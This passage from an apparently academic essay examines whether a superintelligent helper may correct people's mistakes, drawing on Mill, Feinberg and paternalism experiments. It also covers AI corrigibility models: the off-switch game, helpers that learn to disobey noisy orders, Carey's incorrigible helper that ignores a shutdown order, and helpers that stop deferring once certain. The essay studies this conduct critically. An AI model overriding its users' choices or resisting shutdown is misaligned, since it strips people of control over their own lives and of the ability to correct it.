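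On this view, Nora's training plan and Tom's boat are the same kind of case, because both people could accept the correction after thinking about the news. Ben-Moshe even suggests that paternalists might drop the distinction between means and ends, and treat means paternalism as the special case in which the person's present self is already the true or ideal one. This line is more principled than Le Grand and New's, but it gives up one of Cholbi's reasons for thinking that correcting means is less intrusive. That reason was that finding the means to a settled end is much the same problem for everyone, and Tom's question of whether to go on caring about the boat is particular to him.

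### Coercion in the service of people's own values

Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that people reason too badly for their autonomy to be worth the harm it causes them. She thinks that those who would let people hurt themselves irreparably respect human value less than they claim. But she says the law should constrain people only to get them to do what they would want to do if "fully informed and fully rational", as quoted in Fahmy's *Kantian Perspectives*.

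In the clearest cases, Conly has a strong point. If people buy a supplement because they wrongly believe it protects their joints, a ban serves their values better than leaving it on the shelves. But if being "fully rational" includes giving one's ends the right weight, a law could draw only on values people already hold and still impose a ranking that isn't theirs. Someone who enjoys drinking and also wants a long life does not have to put the long life first. And not everyone wants the life with the best odds of happiness; a painter may choose to paint despite expecting to be poor and lonely.

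Fahmy objects even in the clear cases. In her example, which closely resembles Malcolm's treatment of Angus, a friend secretly destroys the cigarettes of a smoker who wants to quit. Fahmy thinks the friend is using the smoker merely as a means to the smoker's own ends, because the smoker has not agreed to the plan and would probably have refused. For a Kantian, competent adults have authority over how they pursue their ends as well as over the ends themselves, and they do not lose it by choosing badly. If Fahmy is right, that authority covers even mistakes that are purely about means.

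Gentler methods still face the difficulty of identifying people's ends. The philosopher Danny Scoccia argues that the nudges Sunstein defends with the economist Richard Thaler are not really means paternalism. One might agree after comparing a GPS device with automatic enrolment in a pension. The driver chooses the GPS destination, but the pension default steers everyone towards saving, including an employee who has thought about it and would rather spend the money while she is young. She can opt out, but the default still pushes against her end. A superintelligence could set a different default for each person, and its nudges would then be means paternalism, provided it was right about what each person wanted.

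### What an ideally rational boxer would want

Conly's standard works only if there is a definite answer to what a fully informed and rational version of a person would choose. Kim (2023), in *Paternalism, respect and dialogue*, uses professional boxing to argue that often there isn't. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant studied boxers on the South Side of Chicago and found them keenly aware that the business exploited them, even comparing themselves to slaves and stallions. They stayed because they thought exploitation was unavoidable anyway, that boxers at least don't have to ingratiate themselves with a boss, and that they personally would be the exception who became rich and famous.

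The last of these reasons looks like an ordinary false belief, since the people who give it cannot all be the exception. The others are harder to dismiss. An expert who wants to ban boxing might still say that an ideally rational boxer would support the ban.

Kim imagines a boxer called Jim and an ideally rational counterpart. Like the parties in Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles of justice, the counterpart knows general facts about the world but not how poor Jim is or how much pain and risk he can tolerate. The counterpart might choose a society that bans boxing, to protect himself from his own bad judgement. Or he might choose one that allows it, because he could turn out to love the sport and need not box if he doesn't. His choice depends on whether he ranks safety above more options. Being rational does not by itself determine that ranking, so whoever idealises Jim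 has to supply it.

This part of the argument should not trouble a superintelligence much, because it has no need to ignore what Jim is like. Kim's next step is more worrying, because Kim sees no independent way to separate Jim's own character, tastes and stable preferences from whatever distorts his thinking. That makes it hard to remove only the distortions. Jim's appetite for risk may be part of his character, or it may come from a failure to appreciate what a serious brain injury would do to him.

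Complete knowledge of Jim's mind would help the machine only up to a point. It might predict that he would give up boxing after a month of visiting brain-damaged fighters, but take it up again after a month with contented retired champions. Both months would teach him true and relevant things, and neither is obviously the neutral way to inform him. If Kim's claim is that every idealisation is arbitrary, it goes too far, since no sensible idealisation would have Nora keep a training plan that damages the knee she wants to protect. The argument is convincing when the answer depends on the order or vividness of the facts, as it might for Jim.

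### What people do when they choose for others

When a person's aim is unclear, a helper has to assume one, and experiments show how humans tend to do this. In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 people in Cologne decide which options a stranger could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 today and €9 in six months; or €4 today and €2 in six months. The deciders could remove options, or leave them all available and send advice. Their own pay did not depend on their decisions.

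Across the main menus, deciders removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything. In 65% of the rounds with a restriction, the decider described the smaller menu as better for the stranger.

The deciders did respond to what the strangers wanted. In one part of the experiment, they learned whether a stranger was patient or impatient, and whether the stranger was happy about it or often had regrets. On average, they set the limit on early money about 31 cents lower for impatient people with regrets than for impatient people who were content. This is roughly what a means paternalist should do, since regret is some evidence that a choice fails by the person's own standards.

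Without such information, the deciders fell back on their own ideals. Ambuehl and colleagues found that the patient deciders were stricter, as they should have been if they were imposing choices they approved of. If deciders had instead been guarding strangers against temptations that they could not resist themselves, the impatient ones should have been stricter. Leaving out those who never intervened, the estimated limit on early money was €1.04 lower for the most patient deciders than for the least patient, when the largest possible difference was €5.

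Deciders also overestimated how much other people resembled them. Compared with the most patient deciders, the least patient expected strangers with a free choice to take about €1.30 more of the money early. Partly for this reason, patient deciders often underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect. Among deciders who intervened, 29.5% of the most patient quarter made this mistake, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter.

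Two further results suggest that much of this was disapproval of the strangers' ends. Delaying every payment by a week removed the temptation of immediate cash, which should have reassured deciders worried about weak will, but they interfered no less. Another version involved no waiting, and strangers chose between combinations of euros and an artificial currency whose value to them only they knew. The deciders could still fear that a stranger would make a mistake, but they had no grounds for objecting to what he wanted. They restricted the menu and called it helpful in 11.7% of rounds, compared with 26.0% in the main version.

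People tend to give weight to their own preferences even when they know exactly what the other person would want. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) had people decide whether to let a stranger choose between a lottery and a safe €15, or to choose for him. They intervened over 60% less often when the stranger was fully informed. In another version, deciders learned what the stranger would have preferred with full information, so a pure means paternalist would have imposed that option. They leaned towards it, but gave their own preference a weight of about one-third. A liking for safety also affected their choices. When decider and stranger both preferred the lottery, the decider imposed it in only 52.2% of cases.

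The stakes in these experiments were small, and many people regard patience and caution as virtues, so the results may not apply to every kind of choice. A superintelligence might also lack these habits. But if Nora has not decided what sort of house she wants, or how much her knee matters compared with a race, the machine cannot find the answer in her mind, so it can either leave the decision to her or supply an answer that is not hers.

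The remaining pure means mistakes are false beliefs about what causes what, failures to put known facts together, and lapses that people recognise as lapses at the time. These count only if correcting them would not make the person give up something else they care about. Tom is mistaken about the boat, but his mistake concerns the worth of an end. Nora is not making a mistake when she runs without a watch. This category is too narrow to support many of the policies that Conly or Le Grand and New propose. It still includes Nora's mistakes about her training plan and her overdraft, and probably the one about her shoes, and a superintelligence would find more like these in almost everyone's life every day.

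## How soft paternalism could come to cover nearly every choice

Nora would probably welcome help with her training plan and her overdraft, and soft paternalism is the doctrine that most readily permits it. Pope (2010), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, calls the doctrine morally uncontroversial because it restricts only conduct that is not substantially voluntary. But it came to be seen that way among people who rarely notice one another's mistakes. If a helper noticed nearly all of a person's mistakes, the same doctrine might permit it to interfere with most of what that person does in a day.

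### From Mill's bridge to Feinberg's sliding scale

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

Mill permits force only when there is no time to warn the man. If the crossing is dangerous but not certain to harm him, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Similarly, Mill thinks the law may require a warning label on poisons, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous, but that requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too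 far.

Later writers turned the bridge example into a general rule. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the bridge, but must let him go if he knows and wants to die. Feinberg's early statement of the rule, quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, also allows the state to step in when self-harming conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. Pope adds that a strong suspicion is enough. Someone who knows that an apple is poisoned may stop another person from eating it, even if only to check whether that person knows too.

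Feinberg developed his position in *Harm to Self* (1986), part of a longer work on what the state may make criminal. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that Feinberg requires a choice to be voluntary enough, not fully voluntary, and that the threshold depends on how large and irreversible the possible harm is. For example, a half-asleep person's choice of a sandwich can be voluntary enough, but their choice to have an amputation probably isn't.

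### The expansion argument

A superintelligence could appeal to soft paternalism as follows:

1. Interfering with a choice for the chooser's own good is acceptable if the choice rests on material ignorance or bias, the kind that changes what a person chooses.
2. Nearly every choice rests on some material ignorance or bias.
3. A superintelligence can detect and correct each of these cases cheaply.
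4. So nearly every choice is open to correction by a superintelligence.

Suppose Nora makes 200 choices a day, and 120 of them could be better by her own standards. A friend and a superintelligence both follow the rule of correcting every such choice they notice. The friend notices 2% of them and corrects about 2 a day. The superintelligence notices 99% and corrects about 119, or roughly one every eight minutes while she is awake.

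The machine would correct Nora about fifty times as often as the friend even if she could improve only 10% of her choices, rather than 60%. It would then make about 20 corrections a day, while the friend would make one every two or three days. The ratio stays the same because it depends only on how many of her choices each of them notices.

Some philosophers come close to accepting the first two premises. Conly does so when she defends coercion by arguing that people reason badly. J. D. Trout, in *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?*, holds that cognitive biases routinely prevent people from exercising their autonomy. Trout concludes that institutions may intervene when the obstruction is serious enough, and that many such interventions are not paternalistic. If that reasoning covered all of Nora's mistakes, a machine could correct her 119 times a day without acting paternalistically.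 It seems more likely that one of the premises is wrong.

### What ignorance and bias permit

The premise that material ignorance or bias makes interference acceptable leaves out Feinberg's question of whether a choice is voluntary "enough". Nora would have bought her running shoes elsewhere if she had known about the lower price. But she stands to lose only a few euros, so her choice doesn't need to be very voluntary for Feinberg to leave it alone. The training plan could permanently damage her knee, so her false belief about it matters much more. Feinberg's scale would therefore protect many small mistakes from interference, much as a minimum-stakes rule would.

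But Arneson also reports that for Feinberg a gross mistake about a material fact automatically makes a decision substantially nonvoluntary. His example is someone who reaches for what looks like table salt but is really poison. Both the mistake and the harm are large, so the example doesn't show what to do about a large mistake that does little harm. Feinberg's best option is probably to stress that the mistake must be gross. Nora knows she is buying shoes and what she is paying, so her ignorance of a price elsewhere is not a gross mistake about what she is doing.

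The rule about gross mistakes can also apply to people's ends. Arneson points out that a factual error may sustain a basic desire, and that on Feinberg's view acting on such a desire can be substantially nonvoluntary. Tom's wish to restore the boat he wrongly believes his grandfather built may be such a desire. If so, a soft paternalist could have grounds to stop him from working on it until he learns the truth, even though he has made no mistake about means.

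A more important limit is that soft paternalism may permit little more than informing people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Feinberg's view, one may provide information or point out defects in someone's reasoning, but must then respect a voluntary choice. Mill allows force at the bridge only because there is no time to give a warning. A superintelligence would rarely be so short of time, since it would know about the bridge long before Nora reached it and could warn her. Mill's example therefore justifies very little use of force by a superintelligence.

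This answers much of the expansion argument, since premise 1 justifies advice in far more cases than it justifies overruling. But information doesn't help with every defect. When Nora spends her savings on concert tickets, she already knows she is depleting her house fund. Feinberg counts an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking as a defect in voluntariness, so a soft paternalist might delay the payment until she calms down. That could justify many delays, especially if the machine is good at detecting excitement.

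Mill's other limit also protects people less as predictions improve. He lets the traveller judge the risk when there is "only a danger of mischief", but a superintelligence might know whether the bridge will hold. It could then treat many more cases as certain harms. Mill's reason for allowing force would still not apply to most of them, because people sometimes accept a certain loss for something they want more, as a runner may when she knows her legs will hurt tomorrow.

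The step from premise 1 to constant correction also depends on confusing a permission with a duty. Pope treats soft paternalism as a principle that gives relevant reasons to interfere, which other reasons may outweigh. For example, a friend may notice the price of Nora's shoes and politely keep quiet.

However, whether people do what they are permitted to do depends partly on how much trouble it takes. Feinberg himself defends laws that require easy rescues, and for a superintelligence nearly every rescue is easy. If it could spare Nora a loss with no trouble to itself, its benevolence would give it a reason to do so every time. It would hold back only if correcting her were bad for her in some way, such as by insulting her.

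A more radical response is to reject premise 1. Arneson describes, without endorsing, a hard antipaternalist who thinks a competent adult's uncoerced choice deserves protection even if it rests on a mistake. This position fits Feinberg's comparison between personal and national sovereignty better than Feinberg's own view does. A country has the right to base its economic policy on false theories, and its neighbours may not invade to correct the mistake. But a hard antipaternalist would apparently have to let the man walk onto Mill's bridge when there was no time to warn him. Few people would accept that, so most need some version of premise 1 and must look for ways to limit it.

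### How many choices really rest on a mistake

Many errors don't change what people choose. Nora may overestimate the vitamins in her breakfast, but she would eat it anyway because she likes it. A survey of cognitive biases can show that people often reason badly, but it takes further evidence to show that they would have chosen differently if they had reasoned better.

People also choose some of their ignorance. Mill seems right that nobody buying a drug wants to be unaware that it is poisonous, but a reader may want not to know who the murderer is, and someone with a family history of a disease may decline a genetic test. In a more troubling case from Arneson, a man impulsively decides to race his car on a windy, foggy road. He hasn't thought carefully, but he may see himself as someone who acts on impulse, and may endorse the decision even if it goes badly. If he deliberated carefully,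 his choice would be more voluntary on Feinberg's scale but would reflect his character less.

Nora's later gratitude would not settle such cases either. Arneson describes young people who start smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Feinberg's test concerns how voluntary the choice is when they make it, so their expected regret does not by itself permit a soft paternalist to stop them. A superintelligence that justified its corrections by predicting that people would later be grateful would be relying on a principle other than soft paternalism.

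An unusual preference is also easy to mistake for a defect. In a note to *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg observes that perfectly rational people can find one another's desires and beliefs unreasonable. One unreasonable choice is therefore weak evidence that someone is generally irrational.

Even a real inconsistency may not show which choice is the mistake. Suppose Nora would rather have €110 in 31 days than €100 in 30 days, but would take €100 today over €110 tomorrow. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, which means discounting a delay more steeply when it is close to the present. Many of them treat the impatient choice as the error. Whitman and Rizzo, in *Paternalist Slopes*, reply that one could make someone like Nora consistent by making her either more patient about today or less patient about next month. They add that real people have a range of discount rates, so a policymaker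 has to pick a point on a spectrum. A machine could not work out the right point for Nora just from knowing that she is inconsistent.

In later work, Rizzo and Whitman object that behavioural economists rejected the textbook model of rationality as a description of people but still judge them by it. They think behaviour that breaks the model's rules may still be sensible. A shopper who buys the same brand every week without comparing prices may lose a few euros a month but saves hours of effort.

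This is a good defence against the charge of bias but a weaker one against the charge of ignorance. The shopper's habit makes sense because comparing prices takes her time. The machine can compare them instantly and tell that she could have bought the same goods for less. Her choice was reasonable given what she knew, but she would have chosen differently with better information. Premise 2 covers ignorance as well as bias, and everyone is ignorant about almost everything compared with a superintelligence.

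The definition of an informed choice therefore matters more than how biased people are. If a choice is informed only when the chooser knows everything relevant that the machine knows, hardly any human choice will qualify. Arneson warns that setting the standard of voluntariness too high would trivialise soft paternalism as an account of personal sovereignty. Soft paternalism is meant to protect voluntary choices, and under such a standard almost no choices would count as voluntary.

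The obvious remedy, expecting people to know only what they could reasonably find out, would excuse little ignorance once they can ask a superintelligence. It would have excused Nora over the shoes when checking meant visiting every shop in town, but now she can easily find out almost anything. If she knows this and doesn't ask, she has probably chosen to do without the answer. She can hardly have made that choice about the knee, though, because she doesn't know there is anything to ask.

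These points make premise 2 much less plausible as it stands, but the number of mistakes would remain large. If half of Nora's 120 improvable choices involved ignorance she chose, shortcuts she would rather keep, or inconsistencies with no single right answer, the superintelligence would still find about 59 mistakes a day.

### What cheap correction leaves out

The premise that a superintelligence can easily detect and correct each mistake may fail at detection, because some mistakes look just like unusual aims. In other ways, a superintelligence would have a clear advantage over human policymakers. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, another paper by Rizzo and Whitman, discusses how a uniform policy covers some people who don't need it and misses others who do, since people differ in which biases they have and how strongly. A superintelligence that knew each person could avoid much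 of this. For example, it would not have to slow down every shopper to protect the few who buy on impulse.

But even if the machine can give these warnings with little effort, Nora has to spend time on them. If each of 119 warnings took her half a minute to read and think about, she would lose about an hour a day. Reading a warning would often be worth the time if it saved her knee, but hardly ever if it saved her a few cents on toothpaste.

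She might also stop correcting herself. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Little Brother Is Watching You*, point out that people have their own ways of managing their weaknesses. Someone who drinks too much may avoid bars, and someone who is too frightened of flying may compare deaths in plane crashes with deaths on the road. Outside help may interfere with these habits and with learning in general. Feinberg made a stronger prediction in 1971, that adults treated as children will in time become like children and lose the power of rational judgement.

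If that is even partly right, acting on the expansion argument strengthens it. Nora stops checking her bank balance because the machine does it, so she makes more mistakes about money, which makes Premise 2 truer and gives the machine more to correct. The effect may differ between kinds of choice, since a person who no longer checks prices may still think hard about whether to change jobs. But a superintelligence that justified its corrections by pointing to people's incompetence would have to ask how much of that incompetence it had caused.

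### Hanna's case that the soft position is unstable

Hanna, who rejects the insult view, also argues that accepting only soft paternalism is an unstable position. Cohen reports that Hanna uses an example from Feinberg, who thinks the law may not force motorcyclists to wear helmets but may require them to attend a safety course before they decide whether to wear one. Feinberg counts the helmet law as hard paternalism and the course as soft, because the course makes sure the rider's choice is voluntary enough.

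Hanna poses a dilemma for Feinberg. If the course is acceptable because it serves the rider's interests even though she doesn't want to attend, then there is nothing distinctively objectionable about acting for people's good against their wishes. If doing so is objectionable, then the course is impermissible hard paternalism too, because it restricts the rider's freedom to decide the conditions under which she makes her choices.

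A Feinbergian could reply that the course, unlike the helmet law, is a way to check whether the rider understands the risk and then leave the decision to her, just as the man at the bridge may go on once others know that he understands. This reply works well for a rider who has never thought about the danger. It is also a reason to exempt riders who can show that they already know the facts. A legislature cannot easily identify these riders, but a superintelligence could, so it could exempt them all.

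The difficult case is a rider who knows roughly what the course would teach her and would rather not hear it. If her refusal is voluntary enough, a consistent soft paternalist has to let her ride. If the soft paternalist still makes her attend because she might die, he is overriding her choice for her own good, as Hanna says. The dilemma therefore succeeds against a compulsory course for everyone, but not against the narrower rule that one may check whether a person understands.

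Hanna could also ask why the required level of voluntariness rises with the risk. If only the person's own choice matters, and not her good, the size of the harm seems irrelevant. The best answer is that the rising standard deals with uncertainty about what she really wants. Few people want to lose a leg, so an apparent wish to risk one calls for more checking, and wrongly letting her go ahead would be a worse error. But a superintelligence that already knew her mind would have less need to check, and so less reason to raise the standard. If it still raised the standard, Hanna would seem to be right that the aim was to protect the person's welfare.

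The other example is smoking. Hanna thinks decisions to smoke nearly always involve impaired deliberation, or too little attention to the weight of one's own values. If such defects permit interference, it is hard to see why smoking, or much else that people do for pleasure, should be protected. This applies premise 2 of the expansion argument to a single habit.

A Feinbergian can answer that a defect in deliberation calls for better deliberation. The machine may tell a smoker what cigarettes are likely to do to him and ask whether he has considered this, and some smokers will continue. Addiction makes this answer less convincing, since a smoker may deliberate well and still be unable to stop. If "too little attention to the weight of one's values" includes anyone who ranks pleasure above health, Hanna's description contains a judgement about how people should rank their ends. Without that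 judgement, fewer smokers count as impaired, and soft paternalism is more stable than Hanna allows.

### Slippery slopes with and without a superintelligence

Rizzo and Whitman, economists who criticise what they call the new paternalism, worry about a different kind of expansion. New paternalist policies use findings about bias to help people reach their own goals with little interference. Their examples range from automatic enrolment in savings plans, through compulsory cooling-off periods and taxes on unhealthy goods, to bans on trans fats. They argue that accepting the mild policies makes the harsher ones more likely, though not inevitable.

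Soft paternalism could spread gradually because each new policy may differ only slightly from the last, leaving no obvious place to stop. A legislature that wants people to be more patient might start with a low tax on fatty food and keep raising it, since no particular level of patience is clearly correct. Whitman and Rizzo add other pressures that could keep the process going, including changed economic incentives, enforcement problems, deference to experts, a liking for simple principles, and people's tendency to treat the latest policy as normal. For instance, if public insurance pays for the results of unhealthy living, people may take less care, which gives the government a reason to regulate how they live.

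Whitman and Rizzo doubt that we can count on adopting the good policy now and refusing the bad one later, because "we" may not be the same people later. They borrow from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea that a distinction can be reasonable (one can give a sensible argument for it) without being effective (people manage to defend it in practice). A later legislature may therefore ignore a reasonable line between the good policy and the bad one.

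Thaler, Sunstein's fellow defender of nudges, answered in *Cato Unbound* (2010) that there was little evidence of any such slide. Prohibition did not lead to other paternalistic laws in the United States, and voters turned against it once they saw it in action. Laws against smoking did become steadily stricter, but Thaler thinks most of them protect other people from smoke. Whitman complained in *My Fears Affirmed* (2010) that Thaler kept to harmless examples, such as where to put food in a cafeteria, and ignored how much further the new paternalists' proposals go. The complaint is fair, but Whitman and Rizzo describe plausible ways for policies to expand without showing how often they do.

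A benevolent superintelligence would remove some of these pressures. It need not give in to lobbyists or share voters' biases, and it might apply the same limits for centuries. But its interventions could multiply even if those limits never changed. Rizzo and Whitman's slope consists of new decisions, each of which somebody could oppose. Suppose instead that a country allows a machine to correct material mistakes when it can find only 2% of them, and later improvements raise this to 99%. Nora's corrections would rise from about 2 a day to about 119, although nobody had voted for a harsher policy or stretched a definition.

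In Williams's terms, human ignorance has been a very effective limit on soft paternalism, although nobody had to defend or even notice it. A superintelligence would remove that limit, and a society that wanted to keep its effect would have to replace it with a deliberate rule. Thaler's example of Prohibition suggests that people can reject a paternalistic policy after living with it. But drinkers knew that the law had closed their bars, whereas Nora might not know how often a machine had changed what she was about to do.

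## How often a well-informed helper would overrule people

Human ignorance limits correction, and any rule that replaced this limit would have to weigh the benefit of correcting people against how often it meant overruling them. Computer scientists have studied a version of this trade-off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a single decision in which a robot can let a person switch it off. The robot has a reason to allow this if it is unsure what the person wants, but the reason gets weaker the worse the person is at deciding. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to a robot that takes a long series of orders and learns from them what the person wants.

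### A helper that learns from orders

In this model, the person and the helper both want whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is. Every action has features, such as its price or its effect on a sore knee, and the person gives each feature a weight. An action's value is the weighted sum of its features. In each round the person orders an action, and the helper either carries it out or does something else. The helper has to infer the weights from these orders.

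The person is "noisily rational", which means that she orders better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always order the best. If Q(a) is the value of action a, she orders it with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(b)/β),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The parameter β measures how random her choices are. When β is close to 0, she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large, she picks almost at random. (Some later papers multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so a high β there means a more rational person.)

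The helper's obedience, O, is the probability that it does what the person ordered:

O = P(helper's action = person's order).

Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the value that its own judgement adds on average, compared with following the order:

Δ = E[value of the helper's action − value of the person's order].

A blindly obedient helper has O = 1 and Δ = 0. A helper adds nothing in the rounds when it obeys, so it can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

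### Why the best helper disobeys

The best possible helper uses all the orders so far to work out how likely each set of weights is, then picks the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues prove that this helper never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. This is because it can always follow the order, and departs from it only when it expects something better.

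They also prove that the best helper always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If every order is the best one available, any set of weights that fits the orders also makes the latest order best, so the helper has no reason to disobey. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the helper eventually learns her weights well enough to spot the mistakes. From then on it follows only optimal orders, and its advantage reaches its maximum.

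So the person's orders eventually stop affecting what the helper does. Once it knows the weights, it takes the best action whatever she says, and it "obeys" her only when she happens to order that action.

Milli and colleagues simulated the process with 10 actions, 10 features, β = 2, and random weights and features. Their helper acted on whichever weights made the orders so far most probable, which takes less computation than the ideal method. It did better than a blindly obedient helper and became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. When the person chose more randomly, the helper's advantage grew more slowly, because her orders revealed less about what she wanted, but it eventually became larger. People who choose badly therefore have the most to gain from this kind of helper, which also overrules them the most.

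### Three insurance policies

Suppose β = 2 and Nora is choosing between three insurance policies worth 10, 9 and 5 to her by her own standards. The helper already knows these values and switches her to the best policy whenever she picks another one.

| Policy | Value to Nora | Chance that she picks it | Gain if the helper switches her | Average gain per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
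| B | 9 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.24 |

The helper overrules 41% of her choices, for an average gain of 0.60 per choice. But about 88% of these interventions only move her from B to A, which gains her one unit.

Suppose the helper follows a minimum-stakes rule, intervening only for a gain of at least two units. It then overrules only 5% of Nora's choices but keeps about 40% of the benefit. If she made 200 such choices a day, the rule would cut its interventions from about 82 to about 10.

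How much of the benefit the rule keeps depends on how carefully a person chooses. With β = 1, Nora chooses more carefully, and 98% of the remaining interventions gain only one unit. The rule then gives up most of the benefit, which was only 0.29 per choice to begin with. With β = 5, she makes many more serious mistakes, and the rule keeps about 69% of a much larger benefit.

These results depend on people rarely making large mistakes, which is a reasonable assumption for slips but not for false beliefs. Nora follows her mistaken training plan every day because of a false belief about her knee, not one day in twenty because of a random lapse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a similar point about training AI on people's stated preferences, where a fixed β treats every departure from what people value as uniform noise and ignores systematic bias. If many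 of Nora's mistakes are like the training plan, more of the helper's interventions would be worth making than the example suggests.

### When the helper leaves out something the person cares about

The proof that the best helper never does worse than an obedient one assumes that the best helper has the right model of the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this assumption can fail. The helper has a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of the person's values. In half of those cases, the error makes it do something that leaves her 50 units worse off, even if she orders it to shut down. She can never gain more than 2 units, so on average she is worse off with the helper than without it.

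A less dramatic error is to leave out one of the person's ends. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a helper that was missing some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When the person pursued the missing end, her choices looked like mistakes to the helper.

For example, suppose policy B comes from a small local insurer that Nora wants to keep in business, which is worth 3 units to her. B is then worth 12 and is her best choice, and with β = 2 she picks it about 72% of the time. A helper that doesn't know about this end still values B at 9 and switches her to A. It overrules 74% of her choices and makes her worse off by about 1.3 units per choice. A helper that knew about the end would overrule only 28% of her choices and make her better off by about 0.7 units per choice.

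The minimum-stakes rule helps Nora here. The mistaken helper thinks she loses only one unit by choosing B, so it leaves that choice alone and corrects only her rare choice of C. She gets a small average gain of about 0.1 instead of a large average loss. The rule therefore protects people with unusual aims as long as the helper sees little loss in their choices. It would not protect someone who gives up a great deal for an end the helper has overlooked.

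Milli and colleagues found that a helper whose model included extra features, meaning ends the person didn't have, was more obedient than one with the correct model, and that its advantage still reached the maximum in the long run. This is probably because a helper follows an order only if some set of weights would make that order best, and extra features give it more ways to explain what the person does. A helper that isn't sure which ends people have should therefore err toward considering too many.

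A helper can also check its own model. Milli and colleagues had theirs obey the first ten orders while it tested whether its method of inference would have followed them. If it would have disobeyed too many of them, it went on obeying. This helper did better than an unchecked one when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were. In the insurance example the warning sign would be obvious, because if B were really worth 9, no value of β would make Nora choose it more than about 38% of the time.

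Other cases are harder to detect. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a robot that estimates how well its hypotheses explain what a person is doing, and relies less on its interpretation when none fits. They concede that the robot can still mistake an aim missing from its hypotheses for slight noise.

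Carey adds that the check fails if the helper can't tell two actions apart. Suppose it classes running with a watch and running without one as the same action, "going for a run". It would predict Nora's behaviour perfectly and pass the check, but would then make her wear a watch every morning.

### When certainty removes the reason to ask

Besides obeying or overruling a person, a helper can propose something and let her decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a helper that can carry out its proposal, drop it, or leave the decision to the person. If she always decides correctly and the helper is uncertain about her values, leaving the decision to her is always optimal. But if she sometimes makes mistakes and the helper is certain about her values, leaving it to her is never optimal,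 because that only gives her a chance to choose wrongly. If asking her has even a small downside, a helper that is certain about her values never asks, even if she is perfectly rational.

Benavoli and colleagues confirmed part of this in 1,000 simulations where the helper learned from 30 noisy preferences. A helper that relied on a single best guess about the person's values never left the decision to her. They conclude that helpers should keep track of their uncertainty, which is good advice for systems that are uncertain. A superintelligence that knew Nora's mind completely would have no uncertainty, so if it had deferred to her only because it might be wrong about what she wanted, it would stop deferring.

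A person may also have no preference between two options for the helper to be right about. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A helper that ranked Nora's small flat and her house with a garden on a single scale would treat some of her choices as mistakes, even though she hasn't decided between them.

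Even a perfectly rational person can lose control if the helper misreads her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. The next block must go at the side for the shape she wants, but could equally well go at the side or on top for the only other possible shape. She puts it at the side. If the robot assumes that she builds as she would on her own, its probability for her shape goes from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is less than one-third, this is still below one-half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top wouldn't have helped her either.

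Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this for one class of tasks by having the robot assume that people choose their actions partly to inform it. A block at the side then clearly indicates the first shape, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. People need some way like this to show a helper that their actions are deliberate.

One way is to let people insist on their choice. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine which refuses an order should give its reasons, and that users should generally be able to override a refusal made for their own safety. In the original insurance example, suppose the helper never overrules Nora but asks her to choose again whenever she picks B or C. If her second choice follows the same probabilities as her first, she ends up with a worse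 policy 17% of the time instead of 41%, and avoids about 59% of the loss. This saves more than the minimum-stakes rule, but the helper interrupts her much more often. Asking again also works only for slips. If Nora picked C because of a false belief, she would probably pick it again unless the helper also told her the truth.

### Putting a price on overruling

In Milli and colleagues' model, the value of a round depends only on which action the helper carries out. If Nora ends up with policy A, the value is the same whether she chose it or the helper switched her to it. The model gives no weight to respect, choosing for oneself, or learning from mistakes.

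The simplest way to include such things is to subtract a fixed penalty each time the helper overrules someone. The table shows the average net gain per choice in the original example, for a helper that corrects every mistake and for one that follows the minimum-stakes rule.

| Cost of each overruling | Corrects every mistake | Follows the minimum-stakes rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
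| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.21 | 0.15 |

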